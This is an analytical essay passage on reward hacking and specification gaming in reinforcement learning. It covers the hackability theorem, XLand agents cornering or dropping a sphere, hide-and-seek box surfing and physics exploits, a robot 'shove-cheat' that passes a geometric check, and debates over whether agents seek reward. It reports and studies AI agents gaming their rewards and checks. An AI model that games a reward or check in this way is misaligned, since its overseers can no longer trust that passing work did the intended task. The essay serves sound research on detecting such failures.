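How close to the designer's wishes does a reward have to be before it is safe to optimize? Skalse and colleagues give a pessimistic answer. In symbols, a pair of rewards is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ gives

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the proxy and the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 each. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, its rewards and the owner's values form an unhackable pair. The worst it can do while increasing its score is give up the kitchen for another room, which leaves the owner no worse off. If only the attic earns a reward, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning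 both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner values more.

In this example the robot has only eight policies because it either cleans a room or doesn't. Real policies usually assign probabilities to actions, and those probabilities can vary continuously. Skalse and colleagues consider any set of policies that includes some policy and all sufficiently small variations of it. They prove that two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies in exactly the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. In all other cases, a proxy that leaves out some of what people want can mislead.

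The reason is geometric. To calculate a policy's expected return, we multiply the reward for each action in each situation by the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that situation, with later times discounted, and add up the results. We can therefore picture each policy as a point in a space whose axes are these counts. The return under each reward increases fastest in a particular direction. If the two rewards have different directions, some step through the space will increase one return and decrease the other. A set of policies with room for small steps in every direction will contain two policies separated by such a step.

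It helps to consider only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that their proof needs, that the policies must not all lie on a single line in the space of counts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an extreme example, a pair of rewards that is unhackable on a set of just two policies. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small steps.

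The sphere goal shows how easy it is to find a hackable pair. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each timestep in which the sphere is at rest on the slope and nobody is holding it. By the rough figures used earlier, an agent that lifts and drops the sphere throughout the episode earns about 166 under the published formula and 0 under the true reward. An agent that corners the sphere for 100 timesteps and then lets it roll away earns a little over 100 under the formula and 100 under the true reward. The two rewards therefore rank the agents in opposite orders.

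But we can infer very little from this about what a trained agent will do. An agent that corners the sphere early and keeps it there does well under both rewards, and a good learning algorithm might well find that policy. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition requires only that a bad switch exists, however unlikely training is to produce it and however little harm it would do, so it includes cases that nobody needs to worry about. They point out that a robot rewarded for washing dishes would give up a cure for climate change to wash one more plate, but is very unlikely to come across such a cure while learning to wash dishes. Their proofs cover only environments with finitely many situations and actions.

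The theorem poses a problem for the view that the formula is to blame, though it may seem to support it. If almost every reward that differs from the designer's wishes is hackable, then nearly every case involves an imperfect formula, including cases where the agent does just what the designer hoped. To explain a particular behaviour, we therefore have to find the specific gap in the formula and show that the behaviour would not have increased the agent's reward if the gap had been closed.

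### Trying to repair the sphere goal

We can try this on paper for Stop Rolling. Nobody has published a test of the repairs below, so what follows is an inference from the published definitions of XLand's relations.

The obvious repair is to say that the sphere must have stopped. But XLand has no relation for motion, so the designers would have to exclude particular methods instead. If they disliked the use of the agent's body as a wedge, they could add a third condition:

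not on(purple sphere, red floor) and not hold(me, purple sphere) and not near(me, purple sphere)

An agent that pins the sphere against a wall is well within the 1-metre limit for "near", so it would now earn nothing.

Throwing the sphere would still earn reward. In the earlier example, the sphere rolls 3 metres up a 20-degree slope and comes back in about 3.2 seconds. If the agent stands still, the sphere is more than 1 metre away for about 2.6 of those seconds, so the agent keeps roughly 80% of the reward. Over an episode of repeated throws, it would earn about 415 out of 900 instead of 510. The agent could also still earn reward with the gadgets. It could freeze the sphere on the slope and step back, or tag it and probably earn reward while it was gone, since a missing sphere is not near anyone.

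This repair removes the one behaviour that keeps the sphere still without a gadget, but leaves several that keep it moving or make it vanish. It also penalizes an agent for standing guard below the sphere, which seems a sensible way to stop it from rolling down.

In a better repair, the designers would specify where the sphere should be as well as where it should not be. If the slope had a colour of its own, they could require the sphere to be on a floor of that colour. A sphere in mid-air or out of the world is not touching any floor, so this would end the rewards for dropping it and for making it disappear. A sphere rolling up or down the slope would still earn the reward, because each reward is calculated from a single instant.

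Finally, the designers could have added a fifth relation to the language, one that checked whether an object was moving more slowly than, say, 0.1 metres per second. This would have been possible because, according to Stooke and colleagues, the simulation's record of the world includes velocities as well as positions. A thrown sphere moves that slowly for less than a tenth of a second at the top of its path, which is shorter than a timestep. A dropped sphere moves that slowly for about a hundredth of a second after its release.

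The table compares what different behaviours would earn if the designers added each condition to the published goal.

| Added condition | Lift and drop | Throw up the slope | Corner with the body | Freeze on the slope | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reward during each fall | Reward until the sphere returns to the red floor | Full reward | Full reward while frozen | Probably reward while the sphere is gone |
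| Agent not near the sphere | Reward only if the sphere falls more than 1 metre away | About 80% of the reward | Nothing | Full reward if the agent steps back | Probably reward while the sphere is gone |
| Sphere on the slope's own floor colour | Nothing over the red floor | Reward while it rolls on the slope | Full reward | Full reward while frozen | Nothing while the sphere is gone |
| Sphere slower than 0.1 m/s (not possible in XLand) | Almost nothing | At most 1 timestep per throw | Full reward | Full reward while frozen | Depends on how the program treats a missing sphere |

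Only the repair that forbids the agent from being near the sphere stops rewarding cornering. Two others, which require the sphere to be on the slope or at rest, match the task's name more closely but would still reward cornering in full.

### Dropping and cornering under the same formula

Stooke and colleagues describe the task as keeping a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope. This description is the best available evidence of what the designers wanted, and the two agents differ greatly in how well their behavior fits it.

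The generation 4 agent, which lifted the sphere and let it drop, fits the view well. It earned a reward each time the sphere fell, although the sphere kept landing on the bottom floor and the agent never did the task described. The gap in the formula is easy to find, since a sphere in mid-air satisfies both conditions. With a further condition on the sphere's position or speed, the behaviour would have earned almost nothing.

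Even so, the formula only partly explains the behavior. Lifting and dropping the sphere earned perhaps a fifth of the available reward, and cornering it would have earned far more under the same formula. As with the flipped brick, the mistake in the formula explains why the agent earned some reward, but not why it didn't do something better. And since neither agent had trained on this task, neither can have discovered the gap by trial and error on this formula, as the Lego arm did with its own.

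The generation 5 agent is much harder to fit into this view. By cornering the sphere, it kept the sphere from rolling to the bottom, which satisfied both the description and the formula. The formula failed only if the designers also wanted something else, such as for the sphere to stay up by itself or for the agent not to use its body. No such requirement appears in the published task description. In their general account of XLand, Stooke and colleagues even mention a rolling sphere as a challenge that may require the player to intercept it, and they add that a player with the freeze gadget could use it to stop the sphere.

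The paper lists standing in a corner for two minutes among the ways in which the later agent had improved, which suggests that the behaviour did not disappoint the designers. They may still have had preferences that they did not write down.

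## The view that the agent found a valid solution

The designers of Stop Rolling asked for an outcome and left the agent to find a way to produce it. People who see cornering as a valid solution think training should work this way, because if designers already knew the best method, they could program it instead.

Stooke and colleagues treat cornering as one of several advances by the generation 5 agent over the generation 4 agent. Some of the others are also methods that nobody prescribed. In one game, a player earns reward for holding a sphere unless the opponent holds a colour that beats it. The opponent always goes for the yellow sphere. The generation 5 agent steals that sphere, although the obvious answer is to pick up the purple one, which beats yellow.

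King of the Hill is even closer to the sphere case. A player earns reward for being the only one at the top of a hill, and both agents stay there and push the other player away. Few people would call this an exploit, although the agent stands in a good place and uses its body as an obstacle, much as it does with the sphere.

Stooke and colleagues wrote these tasks to find out how general their agents' abilities were, which meant testing whether an agent could work out how to earn reward under a goal it had never seen. An unexpected method is at least as good evidence of this as an expected one, so even lifting and dropping the sphere is a partial success by that standard. But someone who wants a sphere kept off the bottom floor would have no use for an agent that keeps dropping it there.

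### Hide-and-seek at OpenAI

The best-known example of agents finding unplanned methods in a physical simulation comes from the AI company OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams of one to three agents each play hide-and-seek in an arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls that changed from game to game. Agents could move, grab nearby objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

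An episode lasted 240 timesteps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earned reward during this phase. At each timestep after that, the hiders received 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite.

The reward did not depend on what the agents did with boxes or ramps. Baker and colleagues wanted to see whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. Both teams learned at the same time, so whenever one team found a good strategy, the other had a new problem to solve. This produced six stages:

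| Total episodes | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to the shelters |
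| About 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and the others from Baker and colleagues. They are approximate. Elsewhere in their paper, Baker and colleagues report that their standard agents needed 132 million episodes to learn to lock the ramps away.

The researchers expected the game to end once the ramps were locked. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing.

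A person standing on a crate can't move it along by pulling on it, because their feet push back on the crate as hard as their hands pull. The simulated agents could do it because the program applied a force directly to their bodies, whether or not they were touching the ground. If an agent was gripping the box beneath it, the same force moved them both. A robot with legs or wheels could not copy this, although one with a propeller might.

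### What the researchers welcomed and what they blocked

Baker and colleagues list box surfing as one of the six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy. Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was unexpected but "exciting". In the paper's discussion, however, the researchers also give surfing as an example of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment, and they call for ways to build environments without such "unwanted behaviors".

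OpenAI's summary of the work includes videos of other exploits. Some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a particular angle, and some hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.

These behaviours served the same purposes as others the researchers welcomed. A seeker could get over a wall by climbing a ramp or launching itself from one. The hiders could keep a ramp from the seekers by locking it at the edge of the arena or forcing it out of the arena. The reward was the same in each case, so the researchers must have judged the methods by something other than reward.

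One possible standard is whether a method would work in the real world. Climbing and locking meet it, while passing a ramp through a wall does not. But box surfing also fails it, and is still one of the six stages.

The researchers may instead have blocked behaviour that spoiled the experiment. They gave agents a penalty of −10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, to keep them in a reasonable space. In a smaller arena, they also penalized agents for taking objects outside. Running away is a good way to hide, but it can leave the seekers with nothing to learn. When the researchers removed the walls and had one agent on each team, the hiders ran away with boxes as movable shields, and only two stages emerged. Box surfing gave the hiders a new problem and led to a sixth stage. Baker and colleagues do not say that they followed this rule, but it fits their choices better than realism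 does.

A variant of the game produced behavior much closer to the cornered sphere case. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers. The seekers received a reward of 3 for each piece they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes.

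The researchers had not foreseen this strategy at all, and they praise it as "extremely efficient and effective". It protected the food, which was the stated aim of the game, but it did not produce the large structures they had hoped to see.

They also varied a penalty for hiders who came too close to the outer walls:

- With the penalty only after the preparation phase, the hiders learned the trap in about 70 billion timesteps of experience.
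- With no penalty, they learned it in half the time, and one hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers.
- With the penalty throughout the episode, they took twice as long, and learned to stay near the centre and push the seekers away with a long box.

The penalty therefore changed how the hiders trapped the seekers but did not stop them from doing it. If the researchers had objected to trapping, they would have needed to penalize it directly.

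### A robot that pushed instead of grasping

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports an unplanned method in a much more practical setting. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model, a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In one simulated task, Move Can Pot, the robot had to move a can to a place beside a pot.

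The model first learned to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of grasping the can, moving it and putting it down. It then practised by trial and error, receiving a reward of 1 if the can ended up in the right place and 0 otherwise. The success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, and the robot learned to push the can to its target without picking it up. Li and colleagues call this a "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut. The robot also learned to push in a task that required it to place one object beside another.

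The learning algorithm shows how a push could compete with a grasp. It compares eight attempts from the same starting position. Suppose two succeed, one by grasping and one by pushing. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the algorithm assigns these scores:

success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7

failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6

Training makes actions more likely when they score positively and less likely when they score negatively. The push and the grasp get the same score, although none of the demonstrations contained a push. If pushing succeeds more often than grasping, it receives more positive scores and becomes more common.

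Li and colleagues present pushing as a new skill and "a more efficient solution". They compare it to the "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that began to reconsider its own reasoning during reinforcement learning. They credit the simple reward, which let the robot find a method absent from the demonstrations.

This view is reasonable, but the evidence for it has gaps. The reward did not favour efficiency, since a slow success earned as much as a quick one. Pushing probably became more common because it worked more often or was easier to learn. The success rates also combine pushes and grasps, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from pushing.

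Whether a push is a failure depends on what the user needs. A push is fine if the can only has to end up beside the pot, but it may spill a can that is open and full. RLinf's *RL with RoboTwin Benchmark*, the documentation for a robot-training library, describes the task as using one arm to "pick up the can" and move it beside the pot. A push violates the literal instruction, but the wording may only describe the usual way to move a can.

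*Prism-GRPO* (2026) describes a clearer failure on the same task. The robot should use its left arm when the can is to the left of the pot, but some policies used the right arm and hit the pot, which was in the way. The simulated pot could then move unrealistically far, and the final arrangement could still pass the program's geometric check. *Prism-GRPO* calls this a "shove-cheat".

The robot can achieve the task by pushing the can to the pot, but it can also pass the check through bad physics, with a blow that sends the pot sliding. Both earn a reward of 1 if the final positions are right. Some of the successes that Li and colleagues counted could therefore have come from such blows, although they describe only the robot pushing the can.

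### Ingenuity and gaming as one ability

Krakovna and colleagues argue that inventing a good solution and gaming a specification take the same ability, and the can task helps to explain why. The learning algorithm searches for whatever increases the reward and has no separate information about what the designer intended. An unexpected solution is welcome when the specification matches that intent, but the same kind of search can produce something useless when it doesn't.

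In Go, the specification is about as good as it can be. The player should win by making legal moves, so a strange legal move that helps to win needs no further defence. The arm that flipped a Lego brick was rewarded for something that only stood in for stacking. The important difference is how well the objective matched what people wanted.

Ease is a poor guide to whether an agent is gaming its reward, although Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as an easy solution. Some exploits are easier than the intended task, such as flipping a brick instead of stacking it, but others are hard to learn. The seekers needed about 270 million more episodes to learn box surfing after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. Cornering a sphere also takes more skill than dropping it.

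If the argument is right, designers cannot remove gaming by making agents less inventive without also losing good solutions. Li and colleagues made a choice of this kind when they left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, because it might stop the model from exploring new methods. With the penalty, the robot might have pushed less but also improved less, though they do not report testing this.

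Krakovna and colleagues regard gaming as a good sign when the purpose is to test a learning algorithm. This supports Stooke and colleagues' positive account of cornering, but it would equally support a positive account of an agent that made the sphere disappear with the tag gadget, if the formula rewarded that. We need to look at what happened to the sphere to say that an agent kept it from rolling down.

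### Deciding in advance what counts as success

The main objection to this view is that people often decide whether a solution is valid after seeing it, calling it creative if they like the result and an exploit if they don't. Researchers who want to show what their agents can do also have a reason to judge solutions valid. The two descriptions of box surfing suggest that this is a real problem, since the behaviour was the same in both.

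To judge whether an agent found a valid solution, designers can write down what they want before training and check for it with a separate test. They should not reward the agent for its test score or repeatedly use test scores to choose between agents, because repeated selection would favor agents that exploit any gaps in the test. If an agent does well under the reward and also passes the test, its method is valid by a standard set beforehand. If it does well under the reward but fails the test, the designers have evidence of reward hacking.

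Such a test can be simple. In *Support2Sim* (2026), researchers trained simulated robots to pick up and place objects. One of their rewards included a stage for lifting an object 4 centimetres. They measured lifting success separately, requiring the robot to hold the object for 1 second with its lowest point at least 5 centimetres above where it had been resting. A robot that flipped the object on the table would fail because the object's lowest point would still be on the table. A robot that tossed the object into the air would also fail because it would not be holding it.

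*Prism-GRPO* separately counts "clean" successes, which exclude the shove-cheat. In 25 real-robot trials for each of three training methods, there were 4, 2 and 6 clean successes. These numbers are too small to rank the methods confidently, but the count separates two outcomes that the simulated reward treats as equal. The researchers had presumably seen the cheat before they defined the measure, since they named it, but anyone who trains a robot on this task in future can use the standard from the start.

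The hide-and-seek experiments show why the test has to match the claim. Baker and colleagues argued that reward measured progress poorly in their game because a team's reward depends on how good its opponents are. They therefore tested the agents on five new tasks, with some further training on each. On three of the tasks, which involved remembering a starting position, locking boxes in the right order and placing boxes on marked sites, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and did better than two comparison groups, though the advantage was small.

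On a task that required building a shelter around an object, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents with no earlier training and ended up about equally good. This is surprising, since they had spent millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were tied to the original game and hard to reuse. The result weakens the claim that the agents had learned a general skill of building. Their shelters were still valid hiding places, because they kept the seekers out until the seekers learned to use ramps.

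A separate test can also be incomplete, since designers may forget a condition in it for the same reason they forgot it in the reward. But they have more freedom when they write a test. A reward has to help the agent learn and be quick to compute at every timestep, while a test can be slow, look back over a whole episode, or use human judges. A test can also rule out a method if the designers care about the method and say so beforehand.

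### Testing the two sphere behaviours

Stop Rolling was a test the agents had not trained on, and the agent that lifted and dropped the sphere still earned reward on it. So keeping a task out of training is not enough, and the designers also needed a measure that captured the task better than the reward formula did.

They could have based one on their own description, keeping the sphere from rolling to the bottom of the slope, and used the velocities the simulation records. The table shows estimated results for four possible tests, based on the earlier rough timings. Nobody has run these tests, and the results for cornering assume that the agent pins the sphere after 20 seconds and keeps it there.

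| Test | Lift and drop | Corner with the body |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken time with the sphere off the bottom floor and out of the beam, while the agent is acting on it | About half a second | At least 100 seconds |
| Sphere almost still on the slope at the end of the episode | Fails | Passes |
| Sphere never touches the bottom floor | Fails | Depends on what happened before the agent cornered it |
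| Sphere stays on the slope for 10 seconds after the agent walks away | Fails | Almost certainly fails |

The longest unbroken time is probably the most useful of these measures. It uses the same two conditions as the reward, but it does not add up many short successes. An agent could drop the sphere a thousand times and still score only half a second, while cornering would score at least 200 times as much.

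Taken literally, the task description requires that the sphere never reach the bottom. The cornering agent might violate this requirement if it let the sphere roll down before throwing it back up, but that mistake early in the episode would not make the later blocking invalid.

Cornering clearly fails only the requirement that the sphere stay up without the agent, and the published description does not include that requirement. Cornering would count as a failure only if Stooke and colleagues had stated it beforehand.

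We chose these tests after seeing both behaviours, so they are open to the same objection as any other judgment made after the fact. But the choice hardly affects the verdict on lifting and dropping, which fails every reasonable test of whether the sphere stayed up. Cornering passes the tests that follow most directly from the task description. On this evidence, cornering was a valid solution to the task as Stooke and colleagues described it, while lifting and dropping earned reward without solving it.

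## The view that earlier training, not this reward, explains the behaviour

Neither agent had trained on Stop Rolling, so the game's reward never changed their networks, and they could not see that reward during the test. They responded to the goal and the camera images as they had learned to in other games.

On this view, the formula tells us how well each agent scored, and the explanation for what it did lies in those other games.

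### What the agents trained on

According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion timesteps on 3.4 million tasks across about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. That averages only about 59,000 timesteps, or 65 episodes, per task. With so little practice at each task, an agent probably gains more from habits that help in many games than from a trick that works in one.

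A program generated new tasks throughout training and used short trials to decide which ones to keep. The agent played each candidate task ten times, and so did a control policy that acted at random. The program accepted the task if:

- the agent was unlikely to get a high score already
- the agent was likely to do better than the control policy
- the control policy scored poorly.

The exact thresholds varied between agents and over time. Several agents trained in parallel, and when one did clearly better than another across a separate set of tasks, a copy of the better agent replaced the weaker one, sometimes with slightly different thresholds. Stop Rolling was not in that set, so this process did not select for agents that were good at it.

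The program might have rejected Stop Rolling even if it had come up. Stooke and colleagues give an example threshold that excludes any task in which the control policy earns a return of 5 or more. In Stop Rolling, even a policy that acted at random would usually earn about 22 from the sphere's first roll down a 10-metre slope alone.

However, a task kept out of training can still have familiar parts. The agents had not met this goal on this slope, but they had handled spheres and climbed ramps, and a training goal could easily include a condition such as "the purple sphere is not on the grey floor".

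### Recognizing that a goal is satisfied

The agents had to tell from the images whether their goal was satisfied, and Stooke and colleagues trained them directly on part of this task. A small auxiliary network estimated which of the goal's predicates were currently true, and during training the simulator supplied the correct answers. The estimates fed into the part of the network that chose actions.

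The researchers also looked for signs of this ability inside the trained network. They recorded its internal activity at 180,000 moments in test episodes and grouped similar patterns into 900 clusters. They then checked how well they could tell from the cluster alone whether the agent was earning reward at that moment.

Stooke and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of rewarded moments and the share of unrewarded moments that a classifier identified correctly. If only a tenth of the moments were rewarded, a classifier that labelled every moment "unrewarded" would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. They counted a property as represented if the balanced accuracy was at least 0.8, and being in a rewarding state met this standard.

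When a goal offered several options, the network's activity revealed the truth of only some of the predicates involved. These seemed to be mainly the ones that mattered for the option the agent was pursuing.

This makes it plausible that the generation 5 agent stopped moving because its network detected that the goal was satisfied. The evidence is limited, though, because the recorded episodes came from other tasks, and information can be present in a network without affecting what the agent does. The researchers had also trained the auxiliary network to provide most of this information, so its presence is unsurprising.

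In another experiment, Stooke and colleagues tested whether behaviour depends on the goal the agent is given. They took 500 tasks with a single predicate as the goal, made each episode 50% longer than usual, and replaced the goal a third of the way through. They scored the agent only on the new goal. It did almost exactly as well as an agent whose memory they had wiped when the goal changed, even though goals had never changed during an episode in training.

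So the agents were not just repeating a fixed routine. But the network's design makes this result easier to achieve, because the part that keeps information from earlier images never receives the goal and so has no old goal to discard. The researchers suggest that this design may explain why the agent copes so well.

### Habits from other games

The generation 5 agent threw the sphere up the slope, blocked its way down and then stayed still. Throwing and staying still have close parallels in other tasks.

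In the test with a pyramid on a higher floor, the agent first looked for a ramp and then began throwing objects around. Training never included a floor that the agent could not reach, so it cannot have learned to build a ramp for this purpose. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or may have learned to stir things up when it has no better response. In the second case, throwing a sphere that has rolled to the bottom of a slope could be the same habit.

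In another test, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one, but not near each other. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute until it happened on an arrangement that worked, and then left them alone. DeepMind describes this as a general pattern in which agents change the world until they recognize a rewarding state.

The habit of leaving things alone has a likely source in training, since changing a good arrangement can lose the reward. Stooke and colleagues saw this as a problem early in training, because it discouraged agents from touching anything. They therefore trained the first two generations with a different reward, which they call self reward-play:

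reward = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

Here rₜ is the ordinary reward at the current timestep and rₜ₋₁ is the ordinary reward at the previous timestep. An agent earns 1 whenever its goal changes from unsatisfied to satisfied or back, and nothing for keeping it satisfied. The researchers returned to the ordinary reward from the third generation on.

Self reward-play could also help to explain the generation 4 agent, which lifted the sphere and let it drop. Under that reward, each drop would earn 1 when the agent released the sphere and another 1 when it landed. At 40 drops per episode, the figure used earlier, the agent would earn about 80, whereas cornering the sphere would earn at most 1. Repeated dropping looks poor under the published formula, but it would have been a much better plan than cornering under the reward that trained the agent's ancestors.

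Such a habit could also have survived from one generation to the next. For the first 4 billion timesteps of each later generation, the new agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. They imitated it only at timesteps that followed an unrewarded timestep. An agent that lifts a sphere off the red floor and lets go makes all those movements while its goal is unsatisfied, so its successors could have copied the whole sequence.

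This view is speculative, and there is good reason to doubt it. Generations 3 and 4 trained on the ordinary reward for billions of timesteps, long enough to change what they inherited. The generation 5 agent had the same ancestors but behaved quite differently. The generation 4 agent may instead have been too clumsy to find anything better.

Two other results show more clearly that training can produce behaviour that the reward in a test does not explain. In one game, two agents each had to put a sphere on a floor of a particular colour. One agent could use either of two spheres, while the other needed a specific one of them. As training went on, the agent with the choice increasingly picked the sphere that the other did not need, although this did not necessarily increase its reward in that game. The agents had never trained on this game against each other, and Stooke and colleagues attribute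 the change entirely to the tasks the agents had trained on.

The other result is a failure in some test worlds, where a chasm separated the agents from the object they had to reach. The agents fell in and could not climb out. The training worlds had no inescapable areas, so dropping to a lower floor had never been a serious mistake.

Nobody has traced where the blocking came from. Training moved towards more competitive games and stronger opponents, so the agent may have learned to use its body to block another player from an object they both wanted. That is a reasonable guess, but almost any behaviour could be attributed to something in 700,000 games. To show that a particular habit produced the cornering, researchers would have to remove the games that teach it, retrain the agent and see whether the cornering disappeared.

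### What half an hour of further training changed

Stooke and colleagues also measured the effect of letting the reward in a test task change the network. They trained the final agent on individual hand-written tasks for 100 million timesteps each, which took about 30 minutes and added 0.05% to its experience. They compared it with the same agent before this extra training and with a new agent trained only on the test task for the same number of timesteps.

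| Agent | Average share of the 900 possible timesteps that earned reward |
|---|---|
| New agent, trained only on the test task | 9% |
| Final agent, no training on the test task | 39% |
| Final agent after 30 minutes on the test task | 77% |

The true shares of the achievable score are higher, because even a perfect agent needs time to reach the objects and so cannot earn 900 in most tasks. The average improvement per task was 340%, much more than the doubling in the table, presumably because some tasks started from a very low score.

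The final agent's performance seems to have come mostly from its earlier training, since new agents scored low and earned nothing in most of these tasks. But the final agent quickly improved from 39% to 77% once it could train on the reward, which shows that its original behaviour, though a good start, was often far from the best available under the formula.

In Make Follow Easy, for example, another player follows the agent around, and the agent has to lead it to a floor of a particular colour. The final agent never managed this without extra training, but did so consistently after 30 minutes of it.

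Stooke and colleagues do not describe how extra training changed the agent's behaviour in Stop Rolling, which would help show whether this task's reward explains the behaviour. If the agent learned to keep making the sphere disappear with the tag gadget, the reward would have directly produced that exploit, and the case would be reward hacking even under the narrow definition, which requires the agent to learn the behaviour in training. If the agent only became quicker at cornering, habits from other games would already have brought it close to a plan that earns high reward.

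### Does a trained agent seek reward?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made a general argument along these lines in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward shapes an agent by strengthening whatever computations led to it, so an agent trained by reinforcement learning need not come to want reward, as people often assume it will. A breeder's choices shape a dog in much the same way, and the dog need not care about the breeder's criteria.

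Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a can. While the robot picks up trash, its network processes information such as the position of the trash and the movement of its gripper, so the reward strengthens responses to trash. The robot might later work out that it could press the button itself, but it has never been rewarded for doing so, and nothing in its training has given it a reason to prefer the button to the trash.

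There are several replies:

- Some agents do pursue reward by design. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one is plainly choosing by reward. Turner's essay limits its claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without planning of this kind.
- A capable agent might learn to aim at reward because that works in every training task. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2022 that an agent which understood its own training would score best by doing whatever earned approval, including when that departed from what its trainers intended.
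- Training favours policies that score well, so an exploit can become more common even if the agent has no concept of reward. Turner can accept this, since it concerns which behaviour training produces and not what the agent is aiming at.

The XLand agents support Turner's view in one respect. A model-free algorithm trained them, so they fall within the scope of Turner's essay, and they could not respond to a reward signal they never received. It would be a mistake to say that the generation 5 agent sat still to keep collecting reward.

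But these agents are an awkward example of mere habit-following. Their goal describes exactly what earns reward, so an agent that has learned to bring about whatever its goal describes will behave much like one that seeks reward. The network also predicts future reward as it plays. When a goal has several options, it estimates the return from each and shifts towards the most promising. In one test, an agent was about to put a black pyramid on an orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent did that instead.

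In that test, predicted reward helped determine what the agent did. The goal in Stop Rolling has only one option, so predicted reward could not influence a choice between options. Cornering, freezing and tagging are all methods of satisfying that option, and the network does not score them separately, so its estimates cannot have led the agent to prefer cornering over the other two in the same way.

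### Why this is not goal misgeneralization

If behaviour comes from earlier training, it can go wrong even when the training reward was correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward encouraged in training. An agent that loses its skills in the new situation has a different problem.

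*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a simulated body. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It earned reward for following the order and lost reward for breaking it. During training, it shared the world with an expert that always visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully, but it followed that player and repeatedly lost reward.

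The reward was correct throughout, but the goals "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the other player" fitted the training equally well. Only the new situation showed which goal the agent had learned.

Cornering the sphere does not fit this pattern, because the agent achieved the goal it was given. Any objection to its method is an objection to how that goal was specified. Lifting and dropping the sphere does not fit well either, because the generation 4 agent satisfied its goal for only a small part of the episode and showed no sign of skilfully pursuing something else.

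Still, an agent can pass a test with a misgeneralized goal. The generation 5 agent might have learned something like "trap any round object named in the goal", which would produce the same behaviour on this slope. Researchers could check by putting it in the same world and asking for the sphere to be on the red floor. An agent that acts on its goal should let the sphere roll down. If the generation 5 agent instead threw the sphere uphill and pinned it against the wall, that habit would have little to do with the goal, and its success in Stop Rolling would have been partly luck. The experiment with changing goals suggests that the agent would pass this test, but those goals had only one predicate each and did not involve this situation.

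### AdA, an agent that sees its reward

In 2023, DeepMind introduced AdA (adaptive agent), which trained in an extended version of XLand with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Unlike the earlier agents, AdA receives its previous reward as an input, along with the camera image, the goal and its previous action. It plays the same task several times in a row, keeps its memory between attempts, and is rewarded in training for its combined performance across them.

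This lets AdA learn about a task without any change to its network. It can try something, see whether it earned reward, and repeat or change its approach on the next attempt. It adapts to new tasks about as quickly as trained human players, and it can also improve after seeing a first-person demonstration.

In Stop Rolling, an agent that cannot see its reward cannot find out whether a vanished sphere still counts as being off the red floor. Its auxiliary network can only estimate this from the image. An agent like AdA could tag the sphere once, observe that the reward continued, and tag it again each time it came back. It could find a loophole in a formula it had never trained on, and its behaviour would then depend on that formula, unlike the generation 5 agent's.

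Whether an agent searches for what earns reward during a test depends on its earlier training as well as on whether it can observe the reward. The agent that followed the wrong player from sphere to sphere could observe that it was losing reward, but it kept following. The expert had always been right during the agent's training, so the agent had probably never needed to use that information. AdA was trained on repeated attempts at tasks whose rules were sometimes hidden, and an agent that ignored its reward would have done badly at them.

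## Whether more capable agents exploit rewards more

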